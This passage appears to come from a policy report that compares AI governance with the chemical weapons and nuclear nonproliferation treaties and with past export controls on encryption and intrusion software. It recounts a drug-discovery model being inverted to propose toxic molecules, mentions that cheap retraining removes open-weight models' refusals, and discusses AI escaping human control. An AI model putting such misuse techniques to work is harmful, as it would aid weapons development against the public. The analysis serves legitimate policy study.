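Finally, the government may want to use the models it licenses, for instance in defence or intelligence. That would create a conflict of interest like the one GAO found at the CDC and the Agriculture Department. Britain avoids this conflict by having its pathogen laboratories overseen by the Health and Safety Executive, an independent agency that runs none of the laboratories it inspects. Congress could set up a similarly independent body to license AI.

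## The case for banning purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

A government could license the few companies that train leading AI models, but it could hardly register all their customers. The diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem, because factories, farms and waterworks use huge quantities of chemicals that can kill, and no government wanted to license every user. The treaty therefore leaves most toxic chemicals in ordinary use and bans the purposes that turn them into weapons.

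### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". Toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them are chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

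The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Governments may also use toxic chemicals for law enforcement and to develop protection against chemical weapons, for example by testing gas masks. Armed forces may use them in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, such as in some rocket fuels.

Suppose a city waterworks keeps several tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits this purpose, and the amount is consistent with it. If an armed group steals a few cylinders to release the gas over a village, the stolen chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as the group has it, even if the attack never happens.

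The convention's wording on types and quantities helps with people who lie about their intentions. If someone claims to be disinfecting a garden pool but has filled a barn with chlorine cylinders, they have far more chlorine than a pool needs. An investigator can show this by counting the cylinders, without having to prove what the owner was thinking.

Even a government may lawfully hold a chemical for one use but not for another. Police may use tear gas to disperse a riot, but in Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre), states undertake not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

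### The three schedules

No inspectorate could visit everyone who holds a toxic chemical, so the treaty also has an annex that lists particular chemicals in three schedules, and governments must report to the OPCW on sites that handle them above certain amounts. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority (NACWC), the drafters chose chemicals by their toxicity, their history of use in war and their commercial value. Governments must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making weapons.

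| Group | Typical contents | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents such as sarin, with little or no peaceful use | Nearly any, though research laboratories making under 100 g are exempt | Any declared production |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
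| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most of the organic chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Chlorine is not on any schedule and is not organic, so a factory can make any amount without declaring it.

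The schedules only determine what governments declare and where inspectors go. A chemical on none of them can still be a weapon under the treaty. This separation between the ban and the lists is probably the treaty's most useful feature for AI. Under the select agent program, by contrast, a laboratory generally doesn't have to register to work with an agent missing from the list.

### Inspections

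On a routine visit, OPCW inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its government's declarations and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of designated laboratories that analyse samples independently and must keep passing proficiency tests to stay designated.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, although it can shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

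The challenge inspection is, on paper, one of the strongest inspection powers in arms control, but no state has ever used it. Governments may fear that the accused country would retaliate with a request of its own, or that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though there is no way to measure that.

### National laws and export lists

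India implements the treaty through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000), which closely follows the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. The Act also applies to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign branches of Indian companies.

The equivalent US law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a chemical weapon or help someone else obtain one. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Read literally, the law covered this, since hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. But in 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because it found no clear sign that Congress meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A purpose rule for AI would need a similar limit, such as a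 minimum scale of harm, so that petty fraud involving a chatbot would not count as a weapons offence.

About 40 governments and the European Union coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, an informal body that first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported supplies. Members agree on common lists of ingredients and equipment, including chemicals that are not in the treaty's schedules, and enforce them through their own export laws. They also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that it may be for a chemical weapons programme. Like the treaty, the Australia Group combines lists with a rule about purpose. The export order on the two Claude models used the same kind of government warning.

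Neither the treaty nor the Australia Group does much to protect chemical plants from thieves. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to have security plans and check staff against a terrorist watchlist. Congress let the program expire on 28 July 2023 and had still not renewed it two years later. Federal officials could still offer advice but could no longer use the program to inspect sites or require security plans.

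### The treaty's record

The treaty had 193 member states as of December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and OPCW (2025) lists North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan as the only countries that have neither signed nor ratified it. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents worldwide. Few arms treaties have achieved as much. It probably helped that old chemical munitions are dangerous to store and that major armies had more effective weapons.

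Syria shows the weakness of a system that depends on declarations. It joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless went on using chemical weapons. In one case, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

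The fall of Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors better access. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). That work may now have to pause because the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely due to unpaid US contributions, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

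The schedules have also lagged behind real weapons. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. A Soviet chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but Novichoks were still not on any schedule. In November 2019 member states agreed to add them, the first additions since the treaty came into force, and the change took effect in June 2020.

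Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent that was still unlisted. Both poisons were chemical weapons under the general purpose criterion, so neither attacker could claim a loophole.

### A drug-design model in reverse

AI could make the schedules even less complete. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had never considered the question, according to its chief executive, Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

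The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally it rewards molecules likely to work as a medicine and penalises those likely to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours, on one of the company's servers, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, which had not been in the training data. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

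The molecules were only predictions, and *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) points out that nobody made any of them. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the experiment, argues that nearly all of them were probably useless as weapons. A weapon needs more than toxicity, and the models of the time could not reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. A government that wanted a chemical weapon could also use an existing one.

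This is a convincing reply to the more alarming headlines but a weaker defense of the schedules. Von Csefalvay accepts that attackers would be interested in an agent they could make without listed ingredients, and says only that current models did not help with this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from an OPCW working group, finds that AI tools can now help chemists plan how to make a molecule, which lowers one of the barriers he relied on. It also says thousands of chemicals similar to known agents may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls.

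Officials could not sensibly add 40,000 predicted molecules to a schedule. Most would be harmless or impossible to make, and a published list might give attackers ideas. The general purpose criterion already covers all the toxic ones, because it applies to toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Any of them made to poison people would be a chemical weapon, even if no chemist had ever thought of it.

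The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals, munitions and equipment for using those munitions, but not software that designs molecules. The company decided for itself what to withhold. It left technical details out of the paper, Spiez Laboratory reviewed the draft, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins has since asked whether the work should have been published at all, and he recommends hosted access for such models.

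### The OPCW's work on AI

Ekins's list of later engagements includes a talk to the Australia Group and an invitation to an OPCW workshop, both in June 2022. The OPCW's work on AI grew quickly from 2024. In October 2024, it held a conference with Morocco on the risks of AI and its possible uses in carrying out the treaty (OPCW, 2025). A working group of 15 experts then met throughout 2025 and published its report in March 2026.

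The working group states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Half of the group's 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own staff and tools, such as software to process declarations and simulations to train inspectors. Several others deal with misuse. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with particular attention to those that give the public access without checking users' identities. It also recommends that the OPCW use AI to look for blind spots in the schedules.

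Another recommendation is to draw up a list of warning signs that national authorities could use, such as unusual patterns of questions, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and attempts to obtain toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. These signs are ways of inferring someone's purpose from their behaviour, which any purpose rule for AI would require.

The group is also concerned about laboratories that customers operate over the internet. It cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations running them. A customer could design a molecule with an AI tool and have one of these laboratories make it, without buying ingredients or touching equipment. Monitoring purchases would then give "only a partial picture", so the laboratories' own checks on customers and experiments would become more important.

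These proposals are sensible, but they come from advisers and place no obligations on AI developers. The group also urges the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, which will be difficult while it lacks a quarter of its budget.

### What a purpose rule could do for AI

An export rule or a licence for a model restricts honest and dishonest users alike, whereas a purpose rule prohibits only misuse. If the Commerce Department had applied a purpose rule in June 2026, a Canadian hospital could have kept using Fable 5, while an American criminal misusing it would have been breaking the law. The treaty also makes an exception for protective purposes, and an AI rule could make a similar one for defensive security work.

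A purpose rule also stays useful as technology changes. BIS tied its classification for model weights to a fixed amount of training computation, and better training methods would have made that figure less meaningful. A ban on using any AI system to prepare a mass-casualty attack would apply to future models and to kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

Even the test of types and quantities could carry over to some extent. A security consultant who says they are testing one client's network has no reason to probe a thousand others. A developer that hosts the model can count the targets, much as an investigator counts cylinders of chlorine. The test works less well for advice about weapons, because an attacker may need only a few good answers.

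For users, though, a purpose rule might change little. In most countries it is already a crime to make a chemical weapon, with or without an AI model's help, or to break into a hospital's computers. The rule would matter more if it also placed duties on developers. The US chemical weapons law punishes people who knowingly help, and a company that never looks at how customers use its model can truthfully say it did not know. Lawmakers would therefore have to require developers to look for signs of a prohibited purpose and act on them.

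### Who could see the purpose?

Making chemical weapons takes ingredients, equipment and storage that inspectors can check, and a plant's records should show where its chemicals went. A conversation with an AI model leaves no such physical trace. The customer in the earlier example, who asked about failing bacterial cultures, might have sent the same questions as an honest microbiologist.

Counting computing power doesn't solve this problem. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the EU and the former US rules relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Even an accurate figure would show only the size of a training run, not what customers would do with the finished model.

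Some proposals borrow the treaty's inspections but leave out its purpose test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an inspiration for a system that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A hospital and an army would face the same limit. This resembles the treaty's Schedule 1, which is strict because its chemicals have little or no peaceful use. A uniform limit makes sense if models above it are dangerous whoever holds them, as Al Ramiah and colleagues fear, but the most capable models so far have had many peaceful uses.

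A developer that hosts its model can log every request, so it is in some ways better placed to detect misuse than an OPCW inspector, who visits a plant only occasionally. But the developer also wants to keep its customers, and close monitoring would intrude on the privacy of the vast majority who mean no harm. An outside inspector might do better to check whether the developer has a working system for spotting misuse than to read users' conversations.

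Nobody can monitor how open-weight models are used. Misuse would still be illegal, but the police would have to learn of it from a purchase, an informant or the attack itself. Investigators faced much the same problem with chlorine in Syria, where the Chemical Weapons Convention made the attacks illegal but gave inspectors no routine way to detect them in advance.

A purpose rule also requires governments to agree on which purposes to forbid. Nearly all of them have accepted that using poison as a weapon is wrong. They have no such consensus about hacking, which many governments use for espionage and military operations, and those governments would probably insist on exempting themselves. An international rule would be easier to agree on for biological and chemical weapons, where prohibitions already exist.

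The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a purpose rule much like that of the later chemical treaty. It prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI law that relied on a purpose rule alone would also lack a way to detect violations. Lawmakers could provide some means of detection by adding a short list of high-risk models whose developers must report them, keep records of use and admit inspectors. As with the chemical schedules, using an unlisted model for an attack would still be illegal.

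## The case for a treaty on the nuclear model

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear regime has inspectors. They can measure plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and a nuclear weapon needs one or the other. Supporters of an AI treaty hope that inspectors could monitor advanced chips in the same way.

### The nonproliferation bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries get them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire such weapons and must accept inspection by the IAEA, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

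In return, members without nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors, and a promise about disarmament. Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* explains that Article VI obliges all members to pursue negotiations towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on its nuclear precedents. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, though nobody can know how many there would have been without it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested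 a bomb in 2006. Many other members resent that the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

### Counting the material

A state with a nuclear plant reports how much nuclear material the plant holds, and IAEA inspectors check the figures. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there at the end. The IAEA judges any shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

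Even for a material this easy to define, the accounts are imperfect. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have to measure it to within 0.1% to notice from the accounts alone that 8 kg was missing. The IAEA, which monitors over 700 declared facilities, therefore also uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The accounts also leave out any material that a state never declared. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional agreement that lets inspectors look for such material, and intelligence from member states has helped expose undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

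Exporters provide another check. The NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of goods to control, including ordinary industrial equipment that could help a weapons programme.

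### Secret from the moment it exists

The United States also controls nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and data on making the material for them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. It stays secret unless officials decide that publishing it would do no harm. As written, the law covers even a bomb design that a private physicist works out alone.

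The government tested this rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, and the magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur that contained similar material. The government dropped the case, the magazine ran the article, and no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

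The case suggests that a secrecy law works only while few people can find the secret for themselves. But Morland's readers still had no plutonium, and the control on material remained in place after the control on knowledge failed. This is the main reason people who want an AI treaty start by looking for a material to control.

### Three proposals for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim their nonproliferation measures at terrorists and small pariah states, and expect the great powers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which would mean licensing each sale, inspecting data centres and supervising the disposal of old chips. A chip can also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and could switch itself off in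 the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

Besides chip controls, they want developers to protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, though not against the best state spies, since that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Counting chips could not enforce this ban because it applies to a dangerous capability.

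Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the proposal closest to the nuclear bargain. An International AI Agency would set standards for the largest training runs, check compliance and help share the benefits, much as the IAEA promotes and polices nuclear energy. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of leading chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Countries would have a reason to stay in, because a stockpile of chips soon loses its value as newer ones are released. A register of chips could begin with reports from just six companies.

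Belfield's plan has no counterpart to the NPT's promise of disarmament. American companies could keep training the most powerful models under supervision, while other countries would need a certificate to buy the chips. Belfield acknowledges that this could look as unfair as the NPT does to its critics, and expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China.

MIRI's draft is much stricter, because it is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which it means an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its limits would bind the United States and China too:

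| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance | A week to two years |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

Owners could keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of a cluster's computations to check that the owner had described them truthfully.

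MIRI's draft also contains the nearest equivalent to Restricted Data. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

The draft treaty's provision for challenge inspections is weaker than it looks. An inspection would need the agreement of the whole executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the council. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services to watch the other country.

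### What a count of chips leaves out

All three proposals concentrate on chips because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Most leading chips come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States. MIRI's draft suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

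Even if inspectors found all the chips, they could still miss some models, because developers can copy weights and running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of their weights were openly available. MIRI accepts in its draft treaty that nobody can stop people from using these models. The treaty would only cap further training on them at 10^23 operations, which is far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. It would therefore do very little to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon from an existing model.

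The accounts would also become less informative each year. A significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. In a shorter version of MIRI's proposal from 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite research showing that it has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen undeclared H100s could then produce it in a week. Progress is sometimes faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of improvement at once.

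This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, although they say this is normally a bad idea. Research is much harder to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips eventually.

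### The critics' case, and some replies

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works and collects the main objections to borrowing from the nuclear regime. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that governments developed, while AI is useful almost everywhere and private companies lead its development. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Governments also do not yet agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

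In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, China has little reason to join a chip agreement while the United States is ahead.

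Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails. The Baruch Plan shows which kinds of proposal rivals reject, and that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect a treaty to work.

Belfield answers the critics more directly. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of electricity and equipment that are hard to hide, even if the finished model is intangible. Government testing can also supply evidence that might help countries agree about the danger. Most assessments find that the IAEA has done well. These points are convincing for the largest training runs, but Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

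Critics also object that inspecting software is intrusive. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build the plant, but under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. Scher's methods for checking a research ban go further and include monitoring software on employees' computers, resident auditors, lie detectors and sting operations. Governments and companies have resisted inspections less intrusive than these. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

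Inspections could be designed to reveal less. Belfield suggests inspecting only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring features. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an AI system could eventually examine the code on site and report only whether it complies. Inspectors might not need to catch everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to 1% to 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. Scher argues that inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small group, perhaps tens of thousands of people. That will help less as AI systems take over the research, because copies of a model are much harder to find than scientists are.

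### How long it takes to build, and how it ends

The nuclear regime took decades to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 with rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The standard inspection agreement for NPT members followed in the early 1970s, and the power to look for undeclared material came in 1997. If the computation needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would drop more than a millionfold in 13 years, the time between the IAEA's founding and that standard agreement.

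Belfield accepts that an AI regime might take just as long but argues that it can grow step by step from existing rules, such as the US export controls on chips. Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will for the full agreement. Export controls could become the suppliers' half of a bargain, but they do not give countries anything in return for what they give up.

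Members would also need to know when the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports such limits but finds that hardly anyone has worked this out. Finke examined the exit terms of the NPT, the Paris Agreement on climate change and other arms and environmental treaties, and found that none sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. This matters little for the NPT, since few people want more countries to have nuclear weapons. A cap on AI holds back medicines and economic growth as well as weapons, so governments will want to know the conditions for lifting it.

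Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI systems that escape human control. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke warns that developers who expected the cap to lapse on a fixed date could spend the time before then preparing to race ahead.

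The NPT lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea used this clause. Finke would allow the same with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Governments would probably be reluctant to accept these terms, and one that left under them would still have its researchers and any weights it had copied.

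## The case against trying to contain capabilities

Some critics expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments agree to, which they consider a deeper problem for an AI treaty than its exit terms. They would therefore regulate how people use AI and strengthen the systems that an attacker might target.

### Why sceptics expect controls to fail

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made perhaps the fullest case against containment in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that enforcing nuclear controls sometimes took military confrontation, even though bombs need a scarce material, and that AI has no equivalent. The core techniques of AI are public, and rivals can match a leading model within months. A government that wanted lasting controls would therefore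 have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access, and perhaps researchers' movement between countries. MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research as well as chips, gives some support to this prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who are not themselves causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A month later, the June 2026 order on the two Claude models did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such actions, but want a stronger justification for them. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

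Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. As an alternative to containment, they favour a broad set of defences. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it "must become central". A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is safer from every attacker who would have used that flaw, whichever model they have, whereas a control on one chokepoint may give no protection once someone gets around it.

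Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, focus more on how controls harm the country that imposes them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium, but Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that a commercial model "is not enriched uranium". Hundreds of millions of people rely on such models, and if the US government can cut off access overnight, foreign governments and companies will look for another supplier. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it marketed as offering access without borders. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models.

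These facts show that customers have alternatives, but they are weaker evidence that controls drove customers away. Z.ai must have trained its model well before the order, so only the marketing can have been a response. Open-weight models are also cheap, which would attract users even without controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China narrowed the gap with American developers during three years of chip controls. This is evidence against the expectation that controls would preserve a large lead, but it doesn't show how narrow the gap would be without them.

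The sceptics disagree about domestic rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China requires a security assessment before any public-facing AI service launches, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that the United States could regulate its own developers without falling behind. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about giving the government power over what companies may release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also proposes dropping export controls that do not work, but would rely on the firms that provide access to models to deal with misuse.

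Many of these writers appeal to history. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The usual examples are encryption and hacking tools.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the US government listed it as a munition, along with missiles and warships. American companies generally needed a State Department licence to sell encryption software abroad.

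Officials also tried to apply export law to academic research. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers were working on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk on this work could break the law. The speakers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead.

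By the 1990s businesses wanted encryption for online shopping and banking. The US government quickly approved exports of software with keys of no more than 40 bits, so Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible values on his institute's computers.

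The export rules first hurt foreign users and the American companies that wanted to sell to them, but they also hurt users in the United States. Many of these users had the weak version of the browser because the strong one was harder to obtain, and anyone writing to a customer abroad had to use encryption that both sides could decrypt.

Determined people could get strong encryption despite American export controls. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

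President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list in November 1996, through the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). His memorandum, in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to the US economy. Exports remained controlled, and the government also wanted companies to adopt "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the civil liberties group CDT, objected that international communications would remain vulnerable because the main American manufacturers still had to follow the export rules.

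The US government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports on 14 January 2000, after years of pressure from industry and lawsuits by two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger. Companies could then export most consumer encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry saw the new rules as a victory.

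Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. Companies must classify their encryption products, report some of them to BIS, and get a licence for certain sales to foreign governments. They still cannot export them to embargoed countries.

The weak keys also outlasted the rule that produced them. Many servers kept supporting the old export versions so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker on the same network could trick a modern browser and such a server into using the weak keys. One such attack, Logjam, initially worked against about 8% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers loved the weak encryption of the 1990s because it made data easy to steal. There is good evidence that the weakness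 lasted about two decades, but much less on how many thefts it caused.

### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then enforce the lists through their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list.

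"Intrusion software" meant software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, alters the system or makes it run an outsider's instructions. Members controlled the systems used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because controlling it could have turned anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone into an exporter.

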